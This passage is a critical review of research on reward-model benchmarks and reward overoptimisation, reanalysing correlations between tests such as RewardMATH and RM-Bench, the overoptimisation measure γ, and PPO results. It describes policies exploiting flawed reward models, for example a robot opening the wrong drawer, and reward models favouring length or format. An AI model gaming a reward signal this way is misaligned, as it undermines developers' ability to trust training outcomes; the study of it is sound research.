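The nearest equivalent is the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, which used 17 reward models and their scores on RewardBench 2. The policy started at an average of 54.1 over nine tasks. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave worse policies. But among those well matched to the policy, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave roughly the same result, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on preference data. The other benchmarks they tried also tracked best-of-n results well but PPO results poorly.

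As in the γ experiment, the measure identifies bad reward models but is less useful for comparing decent ones. This suggests that the problem lies partly in PPO, which may give similar results with any reward model that is good enough. However, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that peaked early and then declined would look as good as one that never declined. Their results therefore can't show differences in overoptimisation late in training.

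One direct comparison goes against what γ would predict. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used PPO with InternLM2-Reward-7B and Skywork-Reward-8B, both from families that Kim and colleagues also tested. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, InternLM2's model had the lower γ and slightly better PPO results with both policies. In the 2025 paper, the policy trained with Skywork's model did better at mathematics, 83.4 against 80.0. These scores are so much higher than Kim and colleagues' that the policies or the mathematics tests must have been quite different, and the Skywork model may be another version, so this is weak evidence. It does show that the ranking of two decent reward models can change from one experiment to another.

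A benchmark may also need to resemble the task closely. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The reward models' accuracy on a cultural knowledge benchmark predicted the policies' performance on cultural tasks with an r² above 0.6, while their accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark had an r² below 0.1. Kim and colleagues measured γ and PPO accuracy on the same 500 problems, so their r² of 0.75 is probably near the top of what a developer could expect. It would likely be lower if γ were measured on different kinds of problems from those the policy is used for.

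In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best of three benchmarks had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with PPO results and 0.26 with best-of-n results. All the rank correlations the paper reports are values that could come from comparing just six reward models. If it did compare only six, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The length of training matters too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested a different predictor much more strictly. They edited a reward model in eight ways, for example to value headings or lists more or less. They then trained six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with each edit and six with the unchanged model, 54 runs in all. Before training, they forecast how much each edit would widen the gap between proxy and gold reward by measuring whether it raised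 the scores of answers that the proxy already overrated. The forecast used only answers from the current policy.

Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranked the edits almost perfectly (Spearman correlation 0.94), but by step 200 the order had reversed. It also reversed when the researchers changed the training algorithm, although three real upgrades of the reward model kept their order throughout. When the researchers recalculated the forecast partway through training, the incentives had changed because the policy was now writing different answers.

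γ likewise relies on answers from the untrained policy, so it may have the same limit. Best-of-n sampling with 1,024 samples finds the best answers the original policy can already write, whereas a policy in training can move on to answers that would hardly ever appear among those 1,024. Kim and colleagues report only the final score of each run, so their data can't show whether γ predicts early training better than late training. A fair test would follow each policy through a long run, repeat the run with several seeds, and compare γ with accuracy at each stage.

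Final accuracy may not reflect all the damage from overoptimisation. Luo and colleagues trained a robot policy to open a particular drawer, using a reward model that scored video frames. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Training on the simulator's record of success instead raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. A measure could therefore predict a policy's success rate well without showing that the policy was learning to exploit the reward model. The same could happen in mathematics if a policy solved more problems but also became more likely to present its wrong answers in whatever style the reward model scores highly. Neither γ nor the PPO scores would detect this, because both measure only how many answers are right.

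## Cheap benchmarks built to track overoptimisation

Measuring γ takes 512,000 scores for each reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a small fixed test whose results correlate with γ. A test with six answers to each of 500 problems takes 3,000 scores, about 170 times fewer.

The researchers built 16 tests from the MATH500 problems. The tests differ in who wrote the right and wrong answers, how many of each there are, and how the results are scored. They ran 14 reward models through every test and compared the scores with γ.

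### Scoring several answers at once

A reward model passes a problem under strict accuracy only if it scores every good answer above every bad one. The average pairwise score is the share of a problem's good-bad pairs that the model orders correctly, averaged over the problems.

Suppose a reward model gives three good answers 5, 4 and 2, and three bad ones 3, 1 and 0. It ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, but scores the worst-rated good answer (2) below the best-rated bad one (3). The average pairwise score for this problem is 8/9, but that one error makes the strict score 0.

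Guessing gives an average pairwise score of 50% however many answers there are. Under strict accuracy, guessing gives 25% with one good answer against three bad ones, 10% with one against nine, and 5% with three against three. A strict accuracy of 20% can therefore be well above chance, and strict scores from tests of different sizes aren't comparable.

With one good answer and nine bad ones, strict accuracy is the success rate of best-of-10 sampling from those ten answers. It should therefore track γ, which also depends on the highest-scoring answer. The average pairwise score falls less when the reward model badly overrates one answer, because the other pairs still count towards it.

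### RewardMATH and RM-Bench

Two earlier benchmarks, both from October 2024, were designed to fix problems with RewardBench, whose maths section pairs a human-written solution with a wrong one by a version of GPT-4 without RLHF. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), from the group that later defined γ, introduced one of them, RewardMATH, in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. It has 483 problems, according to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), each with one correct solution and nine incorrect ones. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports that 14 models wrote the incorrect solutions. The correct one is GPT-4's rewrite of the human solution.

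*AceMath* (2024) contrasts accuracies above 95% on RewardBench's maths items with about 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. Scores drop partly because a reward model has to beat nine wrong solutions on RewardMATH instead of one. But a model that beat each of them 95% of the time would still score at least 55%, so the RewardBench figures must have overstated how well these models judge mathematics. Most language models used as judges scored close to zero on RewardMATH. They often gave every solution the same mark, and a tie doesn't count as a pass.

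*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also plotted true reward against KL divergence for best-of-n sampling. True reward declined less with reward models that had higher RewardMATH scores, while oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, one of the best on RewardBench, was quickly overoptimised. γ later made it possible to quantify this comparison.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *RM-Bench* that many benchmarks take good answers from a strong model and bad ones from a weak model, so a reward model can pass by recognising the strong model's style. For most of the benchmark's 1,327 items, GPT-4o wrote both answers, and the bad one contains a small error. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

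Each good and bad answer is written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every good version with every bad version gives a three-by-three grid of comparisons. Normal accuracy covers the three comparisons where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy covers the three where the good answer has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy covers the three where the bad answer does. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best overall average, had an easy accuracy of 89.0% and a hard accuracy of 46.6%, which is below chance.

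High hard accuracy doesn't prove good judgement either, because it can result from penalising elaborate answers. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on hard comparisons but 57.5% on easy ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing corrections for length bias consistently raised hard accuracy and lowered easy accuracy, so they partly replaced one bias with another.

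Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the results of PPO training, against 0.21 for RewardBench. They call the RM-Bench correlation strong in their abstract, but its p-value is 0.07. They used only four reward models, and the p-values are consistent with 12 data points, one for each reward model in each of maths, code and safety. Points from the same reward model aren't independent, so the evidence is even weaker than the p-value suggests.

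Scores on RM-Bench have since risen close to the maximum. The best model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which has 8 billion parameters, reaches 93.5% hard accuracy and averages 96.0% overall. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses RewardBench and RM-Bench as its two tests.

### The 16 designs

Eight of the designs Kim and colleagues tested compare one right answer with one wrong one. The right answer is either the human solution or GPT-4o's step-by-step rewrite of it. The table shows the r² between each design's scores and γ, which is measured against correctness using solutions from MetaMATH-Mistral-7B.

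| Source of the wrong answer | Human solution | GPT-4o rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Gemma2-27B | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Drawn at random from many models | 0.25 | 0.82 |

The human solution against unaligned GPT-4 is the design of RewardBench's maths section, and its scores reveal almost nothing about γ.

The other eight designs use several answers. "Restyled" means that GPT-4o wrote one answer in the three styles of RM-Bench.

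| Right answers | Wrong answers | r², strict accuracy | r², average pairwise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rewrite | 3 restyled | 0.21 | |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 3 from many models | 0.92 | |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 9 from many models | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 3 restyled | 3 restyled | | 0.41 |
| 3 restyled | 3 from many models | | 0.68 |
| 3 from many models | 3 from many models | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The design that compares a GPT-4o rewrite of the correct answer with nine wrong answers is essentially RewardMATH, and the one that compares three restyled correct answers with three restyled wrong ones is the same as RM-Bench. By this standard, RewardMATH was already about as good as any later design.

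With only 14 reward models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.82 to 0.98 for an r² of 0.94, and about 0.52 to 0.94 for an r² of 0.82. The results clearly separate the RewardBench design from the best designs, but they are too imprecise to rank the best designs. The tests and γ also use the same 500 problems, so it is unknown how well a test built on one set of problems predicts γ on another.

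The correlations are lower when γ comes from Llama3-8B-Instruct's solutions, but the broad pattern is the same. Comparing three right answers with three wrong ones gives a correlation of 0.84 with strict scoring, comparing the GPT-4o rewrite with one random wrong answer gives 0.60, and the RewardBench design gives 0.01.

### Clues other than correctness

Human solutions in this set average 218.9 tokens and machine-written ones 407.1, because people skip steps they can do in their heads. A reward model that simply prefers short answers will therefore often choose the human solution, and one that prefers long answers will often reject it, in either case without needing to check the mathematics.

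This effect can be large for individual reward models. When the wrong answers came from many models, replacing the human solution with GPT-4o's rewrite lowered the accuracy of oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b from 79.5% to 50.6% and raised that of GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg from 27.8% to 68.9%. When the wrong answers came from unaligned GPT-4, the same replacement lowered the oasst model's accuracy from 95.1%, which had tied it for third place among the 14 models, to 20.2%. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign of length bias.

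But length can't be the only clue. GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg usually scores human solutions below those from the other models, yet it scores them above unaligned GPT-4's answers 89.3% of the time. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found that right and wrong solutions in RewardBench's maths items also differ in format. Every right solution puts the final result in a box, and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". When they swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy dropped from above 95% to 73%. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) acknowledges this flaw but still uses RewardBench because it is widely known.

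Using machine-written text for both the right and wrong answers removes the largest of these differences, which is probably why r² rises from 0.25 to 0.82 with random wrong answers. But smaller clues may remain, because GPT-4o writes all the right answers and a mixture of models writes the wrong ones.

### Wrong answers from one model or many

If all the wrong answers come from one model, they share its style of layout and reasoning, and a reward model's bias toward that style affects its score on every problem. The measured gap between two reward models can therefore depend on which model wrote the wrong answers. GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg beat the oasst model by 37 percentage points when the wrong answers came from Qwen1.5-7B, but by only 8 when they came from Gemma2-27B.

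Kim and colleagues tried two more sources of wrong answers, Mixtral-8x7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With GPT-4o's rewrite as the right answer, r² ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 across the four single sources and reached 0.82 for a random mixture. Mixing didn't help when the right answers were human solutions, because length already separated right answers from wrong ones. The mixture's r² was then 0.25, below the 0.33 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite alone.

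Restyling one answer is an easier way to get several, but the restyled versions mostly repeat the same content. One MATH500 problem asks for the smallest positive integer that makes a perfect cube when multiplied by 240. The correct answer is 900. All three restyled wrong solutions contain the same mistake and give 450, so a reward model that misses the mistake in one will probably miss it in all three. The wrong solutions from three different models contain different mistakes and give 120, 225 and 3.

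Kim and colleagues measured this difference with embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. Their diversity score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. Wrong answers from many models scored 0.0265, and restyled wrong answers scored 0.0056. The gap was much smaller for right answers, 0.0151 against 0.0107, perhaps because correct solutions to the same problem tend to be similar.

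Varied answers still help on both sides of the comparison. With three answers on each side and average pairwise scoring, replacing restyled wrong answers with wrong answers from many models raised r² from 0.41 to 0.68, and replacing the restyled right answers as well raised it to 0.89. The first replacement also changed the source of the mistakes from GPT-4o alone to many models, so some of that gain may come from the wider range of models rather than from avoiding restyled copies.

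The three styles differ in length, which could have weakened the restyled designs for the same reason as the human solutions. To check this, the researchers recalculated the score using only comparisons within a style. r² fell further, from 0.41 to 0.34, so the length differences between styles don't explain the poor result.

### Why more comparisons help

When GPT-4o's rewrite is the right answer and scoring is strict, r² rises from 0.82 with one wrong answer to 0.92 with three and 0.94 with nine. A single wrong answer may be an obvious blunder that any reward model would score low, but with nine, the right answer must outscore the most convincing of them. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* describes judging a reward model by a single comparison as a hasty generalisation.

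Extra wrong answers more likely improve the result by changing what the test measures than by averaging out luck on individual problems. Best-of-n sampling fails when even one wrong answer gets a very high score, and a strict test with several wrong answers detects that failure. Luck can't account for much of the gain, because it had almost averaged out over the roughly 500 problems in the one-against-one test. When Kim and colleagues drew a different set of random wrong answers for that test, r² changed only from 0.820 to 0.819.

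### Strict accuracy against the average pairwise score

Kim and colleagues conclude that strict accuracy tracks overoptimisation better than the average pairwise score, but the two comparisons supporting this are weaker than they look.

With three right and three wrong answers from many models, r² is 0.94 for strict accuracy and 0.89 for the average. But the two scores put the 14 reward models in nearly the same order. Their rank correlations with γ, calculated from the published scores and ignoring the sign, are 0.96 and 0.95. The difference in r² comes from the top of the range, where the average pairwise score levels off:

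| Reward model | γ | Strict accuracy | Average pairwise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen2.5-7B | 0.416 | 39.4% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.457 | 34.1% | 78.5% |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 0.598 | 31.3% | 76.4% |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 0.661 | 26.4% | 74.0% |
| oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 0.994 | 8.1% | 56.8% |

This is why a straight line fits the strict scores better. Without the two best reward models, r² is 0.89 for strict accuracy and 0.91 for the average. Strict accuracy may still be more useful for telling strong reward models apart, but two models are little evidence for that.

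The other comparison uses one right answer and nine wrong ones, with r² values of 0.94 and 0.85. Its published average pairwise scores don't seem to be averages of pairwise accuracy. The average over nine random wrong answers should be close to the accuracy against a single random wrong answer, but it is 15 to 26 percentage points lower for every reward model. The oasst model, for example, scores 50.6% against one wrong answer and 27.0% against nine.

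The figures look more like mean reciprocal rank, which RewardMATH reports alongside strict accuracy. It scores each problem as 1 divided by the right answer's rank. With ten answers, random guessing would average 29%, close to the scores of the weakest reward models. If the figures are mean reciprocal rank, the comparison with strict accuracy can't be used to judge the average pairwise score.

How well the two scores predict PPO results is a separate matter, and there the average pairwise score has the advantage.

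### Code and safety

Kim and colleagues then tried the design with three good and three bad answers from different models on code and safety, using the average pairwise score. They tested nine reward models that score whole answers, with Llama3-8B-Instruct as the policy. They compared the test scores with the results of best-of-16 sampling and didn't measure γ in either domain, so these experiments support the way the test is built but not its link with overoptimisation.

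For code, the new test uses answers from five language models, checked with unit tests. It predicted best-of-16 results on a separate set of programming problems better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did, by both r² and rank correlation.

The safety test covers two mistakes, helping with a harmful request and refusing a harmless one. The researchers used best-of-16 sampling with nine language models on 200 prompts, half of them harmful. Some of the models were weaker and more likely to give harmful answers. Reward models with better RM-Bench safety scores led to less appropriate behaviour, a strong correlation in the wrong direction.

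The new test had a rank correlation above 0.6, but its r² was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to unstable results from using a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether the policy had refused or complied. With nine reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a value just above 0.6 could also be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the test answers, and any mistakes it made consistently in both roles would inflate the correlation.

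Tool calling, in which a model must choose the right software function and fill in its inputs, offers further evidence that tests that need little compute can work outside mathematics. *ToolRM* (2025) compared 11 reward models' scores on a small benchmark, FC-RewardBench, with their results in best-of-32 sampling, using six policies and five sets of tasks. The average correlation was 0.84 (an r² of about 0.71), and the averages for individual policies ranged from 0.62 to 0.94. Three of the reward models were specialist models trained by the same researchers. If they did well on both measures, they would have widened the range of scores and strengthened the correlation.

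### Larger reward models and tasks without a right answer

The largest of the 14 reward models has 20 billion parameters, and Kim and colleagues list the lack of larger reward models and policies as a limitation. Size may matter in ways that a fixed test misses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained policies with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores generally produced better policies, but not always. Nobody appears to have checked whether the best of the 16 designs would do better with reward models of this size.

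Also, no one has tested these designs on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as creative writing. A simpler test gave misleading results on that task. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges to choose the better of two stories. Some judges reasoned before choosing, while others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model on a fixed set of story pairs.

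The researchers then trained policies with these judges. At each step, the policy wrote new pairs of stories, the judge picked the better story in each pair, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like it. In seven of eight matched settings, the judges that gave only a verdict produced the better policy according to the gold model. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at a rating of 961. The one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460.

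Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold model is also an imperfect standard, agreeing with the ranking by Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. The fixed test compared only two stories at a time, and a test with several good and bad stories per prompt might have predicted the outcome better. But strict accuracy requires a clear division between good and bad answers. The final result provides one in mathematics, while the makers of a story test would have to choose how to separate good stories from bad ones.

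## The trade-off between tracking overoptimisation and predicting performance

Kim and colleagues built their 16 tests to find a substitute for γ that takes less compute, but they warn against simply choosing the test that matches γ most closely. In their results, tests that track γ better also predict PPO performance better, but this link weakens once the r² with γ passes about 0.9. One test has an r² of 0.83 with PPO performance, while another, chosen for its closer match with γ, has an r² of only 0.74. They compare this to Goodhart's law and conclude that γ should serve as "a useful tool, rather than the end goal".

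The advice is sensible, but the evidence for a decline is weak. It rests on one test, and the 0.83 and 0.74 come from scoring the same answers in two ways.

### The argument in steps

Kim and colleagues don't set their reasoning out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. γ predicts how well an optimised policy performs, though not perfectly.
2. Tests that track γ more closely generally predict PPO performance better.
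3. Above an r² of about 0.9 with γ, closer tracking makes the prediction of PPO worse.
4. This happens because γ reflects particular choices about optimisation, so a test tuned to match it would be valid only for those choices.
5. Developers should therefore use γ to check benchmarks and should not build benchmarks to match it.

The PPO experiments support the claim that γ predicts performance, with an r² of 0.75 over ten reward models for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. The published scores also suggest that tests which track γ well tend to predict PPO results better than tests which don't, but the supposed decline above 0.9 is much harder to find.

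Kim and colleagues explain the decline by saying that γ depends on choices such as the reinforcement learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, but they measure γ with best-of-n sampling, which involves neither. PPO results do depend on those choices, so there is good reason not to expect γ to predict them very well. But that doesn't explain why a test that matches γ more closely should predict PPO results less well.

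The conclusion could be right even without a decline, because developers would still gain nothing by pursuing a perfect match if closer tracking merely stopped helping.

### All 16 tests

Kim and colleagues show the relation in a graph. The PPO column below is recalculated from their published scores for the ten reward models they used to train MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. The γ column gives their own figures for all 14 reward models. "Many" means the answers came from many language models.

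| Right answers | Wrong answers | Scoring | r² with γ | r² with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 restyled | 3, many | average | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 1, Qwen1.5-7B | one pair | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 1, many | one pair | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 9, many | average | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 3, many | 3, many | average | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 3, many | strict | 0.92 | 0.74 |
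| GPT-4o rewrite | 9, many | strict | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 3, many | 3, many | strict | 0.94 | 0.74 |

The other eight tests have an r² of 0.50 or less with γ and 0.40 or less with PPO. The test that compares a human solution with one from unaligned GPT-4, which is RewardBench's maths design, has an r² of practically zero with PPO. Tests that barely track γ therefore also predict PPO results poorly.

Across the eight tests in the table, r² with PPO is roughly level, with one exception. The three tests with an r² above 0.9 with γ have an average r² of 0.72 with PPO, and four of the other five average 0.69. Only the average score with three right and three wrong answers is notably higher, and without it the results show no peak followed by a decline.

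That 0.83 is also the highest of 16 noisy r² values. Even if the good tests all predicted PPO performance equally well, one would come first by luck, and its r² would probably overstate how well it predicts. A different test might come first if someone repeated the PPO runs.

The table's row for the test with nine wrong answers can't show whether average scoring suits PPO better than strict scoring. The published average scores for that test look like mean reciprocal ranks, as discussed earlier, and recalculating their correlation with γ gives an r² of 0.93, not the reported 0.85. The same calculation reproduces the reported figures for the strict scores and for both three-against-three scores, so the reported 0.85 may come from a different set of scores.

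### One set of answers, two scores

The 0.83 is for the average pairwise score on the three-against-three test, and the 0.74 matches strict accuracy on the same test. (Strict accuracy on the test with one right answer and three wrong ones also gives 0.74.) The two three-against-three measures use the same six answers per problem and the same numbers from each reward model, and differ only in how they count errors.

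The average score and strict accuracy rank the ten reward models identically except for two pairs of neighbours. The ranking by PPO performance matches the average score on one pair, placing Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 above GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg, and strict accuracy on the other, placing beaver-7b-v2.0-reward above oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b. Both scores have a rank correlation of 0.92 with PPO performance, compared with 0.87 for γ.

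A developer using the test to choose which of two reward models would train the better policy would therefore do equally well with either score. The gap between 0.83 and 0.74 comes from the spacing between the scores. This table shows how many percentage points each measure rises from a weak reward model (oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b) to a middling one (Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2), and from there to the gold model.

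| Measure | Weak to middling | Middling to gold model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 12.1 | 19.2 |
| Average pairwise score | 15.7 | 7.2 |
| Best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 | 13.2 | 16.8 |
| PPO accuracy on MATH500 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

PPO accuracy rises quickly among weak reward models and then levels off. The average pairwise score also levels off, so a straight line fits the two well. Best-of-64 accuracy and strict accuracy both keep rising, so best-of-64 accuracy has a more linear relationship with strict accuracy than with the average score. Over all 14 reward models, its r² is 0.94 with strict accuracy and 0.87 with the average score, but here too the rank correlations are almost identical, at 0.97 and 0.96.

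The effect of spacing can be checked by replacing each strict score with its logarithm. This keeps the test and the order of the reward models the same, but compresses the differences between the highest scores. For the ten reward models, the r² with PPO rises from 0.74 to 0.79, while the r² with γ falls from 0.98 to 0.92. So changing the scale of one test's scores can reproduce at least part of the apparent trade-off.

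### Strict rankings and steady signals

Kim and colleagues think the difference arises because best-of-n sampling needs a precise ranking, while PPO needs a stable learning signal. If so, strict accuracy would suit best-of-n sampling and the average score would suit PPO.

This is plausible because if a reward model usually scores good answers above bad ones, most PPO updates push the policy in the right direction, even when one wrong answer scores above the right ones. The average pairwise score roughly measures the model's tendency to rank good answers above bad ones. Hou's experiment with damaged checkers, described earlier, also supports this, since random errors hurt selection much more than training, which averaged them out.

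Comparing the two scores doesn't test this explanation, though, because both count only which answer the reward model put higher, not by how much. Multiplying a model's rewards by 100, or squeezing its top rewards together, would change the signal that PPO receives but leave both scores the same. Neither score directly measures steadiness, which may matter to PPO. A proper experiment would compare reward models that rank answers equally well but differ in how steady their rewards are.

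Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, makes a related criticism of reward model benchmarks in general. They report how often a reward model picks the best answer but neglect calibration, or whether the sizes of its scores are meaningful. Gehrmann suspects that this contributes to the weak link between benchmark results and the performance of trained policies. The criticism is not quite fair to RewardBench 2, which it names, because one of that benchmark's six parts does test the size of score differences. For this part, Malik and colleagues wrote 102 prompts with several equally valid answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. A reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" would teach a policy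 an arbitrary preference, which neither strict accuracy nor the average score would reveal.

Averages may not always suit training, however. Gehrmann cites Frick and colleagues, who found that pessimistic scores predicted the results of training better than averages did. They applied the pessimism across whole categories of prompt, such as maths or coding, which isn't the same as scoring strictly within a problem. The finding still suggests that training can exploit a reward model's weak spots, which an average tends to hide.

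### Whether the difference could be chance

With ten reward models, the 95% confidence interval for r² with PPO scores runs from about 0.44 to 0.96 for the average score and from about 0.26 to 0.93 for strict accuracy. The intervals largely overlap, but that alone doesn't show whether the two r² values differ. Both values come from the same ten reward models and PPO scores, so they share much of their error, and the difference between them could be estimated more precisely than either value.

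García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, criticises the habit of judging such differences by eye and compares ten statistical tests for two correlations that share a variable. One of them, Williams' test, gives t = 1.02 with 7 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.34) for the average and strict scores. If the two scores predicted PPO results equally well, a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time. The p-value is approximate, since these PPO experiments cover only ten reward models and García-Pérez's simulations used samples of 20 or more.

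If the true correlations equalled the measured ones, researchers would need about 55 reward models, each with its own PPO run, to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

A single reward model, Eurus-RM-7b, also has a large influence on the figures, which change when it is left out. It produced a better policy than expected from its γ, although noise in the PPO scores could account for that.

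| Predictor of PPO accuracy | Ten reward models | Without Eurus-RM-7b |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Average score | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Strict accuracy | 0.74 | 0.82 |

If Eurus-RM-7b is excluded, the average score has no advantage over γ, and its lead over strict accuracy shrinks from 0.09 to 0.04. There is no particular reason to exclude it, but a general claim about benchmarks shouldn't depend so much on one training run.

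The second policy, Llama3-8B-Instruct, offers a partial check. Across nine reward models, the r² with PPO is 0.82 for the average score, 0.78 for strict accuracy and 0.82 for γ. The average score is again ahead of strict accuracy, but by less, and their rank correlations are nearly equal at 0.88 and 0.87. Seven of the nine reward models were also among the ten used with the first policy, so this isn't independent evidence about how the scores work on other reward models. It also can't test what happens when a test's r² with γ is above 0.9, because none of the 16 tests reaches that level with this policy.

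The PPO figures are also unstable. The test with three restyled right answers and three wrong ones from many models has an r² of 0.75 with PPO for the first policy and 0.44 for the second.

### The limit set by γ itself

Tests that track γ very closely have an r² near 0.75 with PPO because γ itself has an r² of 0.75 with PPO for these ten reward models. The scores of a benchmark that matched γ perfectly would be γ on another scale, so they would predict PPO exactly as well as γ does. A benchmark can predict PPO better than that only if it differs from γ in a way that happens to improve the prediction.

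The correlations determine how large the departure can be. Let ρ₁ be the correlation between a benchmark and γ, and ρ₂ the correlation between γ and PPO performance, with the sign of γ reversed so that higher is better. If all three quantities are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, each benchmark score is the sum of ρ₁γ, which is the part γ predicts, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with γ and has variance 1 − ρ₁². PPO performance is likewise the sum of ρ₂γ and a remainder with variance 1 − ρ₂².

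The parts that γ predicts contribute ρ₁ρ₂ to the correlation between the benchmark and PPO. The remainders contribute c√((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²)), where c is the correlation between the two remainders. Since c must lie between −1 and 1, the correlation between the benchmark and PPO must lie within

ρ₁ρ₂ ± √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²))

García-Pérez gives the same range, which can be surprisingly wide. The online post *when is correlation transitive* shows that when both known correlations equal a, the lower limit is 2a² − 1. If a benchmark had an r² of 0.7 with γ, and γ had an r² of 0.7 with PPO, the correlation between the benchmark and PPO could be as low as 0.4, an r² of 0.16. With r² values of 0.5, the correlation could be zero. So a benchmark that tracks γ fairly well may not predict PPO, even if γ predicts PPO fairly well.

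The correlations are stronger here. The formula requires all three correlations to come from the same reward models, so the table uses the ten with PPO results. This is why its r² values with γ differ from the published ones, which cover 14 models. The fourth column gives what the r² with PPO would be if c were zero, that is, if the benchmark contained no useful information about PPO beyond what it shares with γ.

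| Test | r² with γ | Possible r² with PPO | r² if c = 0 | Actual r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 restyled right, 3 wrong, average | 0.71 | 0.21 to 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 3 right, 3 wrong, average | 0.89 | 0.43 to 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1 right, 9 wrong, strict | 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 3 right, 3 wrong, strict | 0.98 | 0.61 to 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Perfect match with γ | 1.00 | 0.75 only | 0.75 | |

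The strict three-against-three test's 0.74 is almost exactly what a slightly imperfect copy of γ would score. The average score does better than expected, because the part of it that γ can't predict correlates with PPO at about 0.57. With ten reward models, that correlation has a p-value of about 0.11, so the extra information may be real or due to chance.

Under the formula, a test can track γ more closely without its link with PPO weakening. A test with an r² of 0.98 with γ could still reach 0.87 with PPO, and the limit falls below 0.83 only when the r² with γ exceeds 0.99. But the more closely a test tracks γ, the less its r² with PPO can differ from γ's own, in either direction. Closer tracking therefore eventually lowers the r² of tests that predict PPO better than γ does and raises it for tests that predict PPO worse. As a result, a graph that includes one unusually good test will appear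 to peak and then decline towards 0.75.

### Whether this is Goodhart's law

Goodhart observed in 1975, as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". Kim and colleagues put no such pressure on γ. They designed 16 tests to compare different sources of answers and ways of scoring, then measured how each one correlated with γ, without adjusting any test to raise that correlation. If the tests closest to γ had a weaker link with PPO, that would reflect those particular tests and wouldn't be evidence that targeting γ had spoiled it.

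Choosing among designs is arguably a form of optimisation. A researcher who builds 16 tests and publishes the one with the highest r² with γ is doing best-of-16 sampling on benchmarks, and best-of-n sampling can cause overoptimisation even though it doesn't change the answers it chooses from.

This reply is correct, but there are only 16 tests, and many are closely related. Picking the best of them is mild selection, which mostly causes the regressional kind of Goodhart effect. In the example from *Embedded Agency*, choosing basketball players by height alone won't find the best players, but it will usually find better ones than choosing at random. Likewise, the lead of the test with the highest r² with γ is probably partly luck, and that test may predict PPO less well than its r² suggests. On average, it should still predict PPO at least as well as a test that tracks γ poorly.

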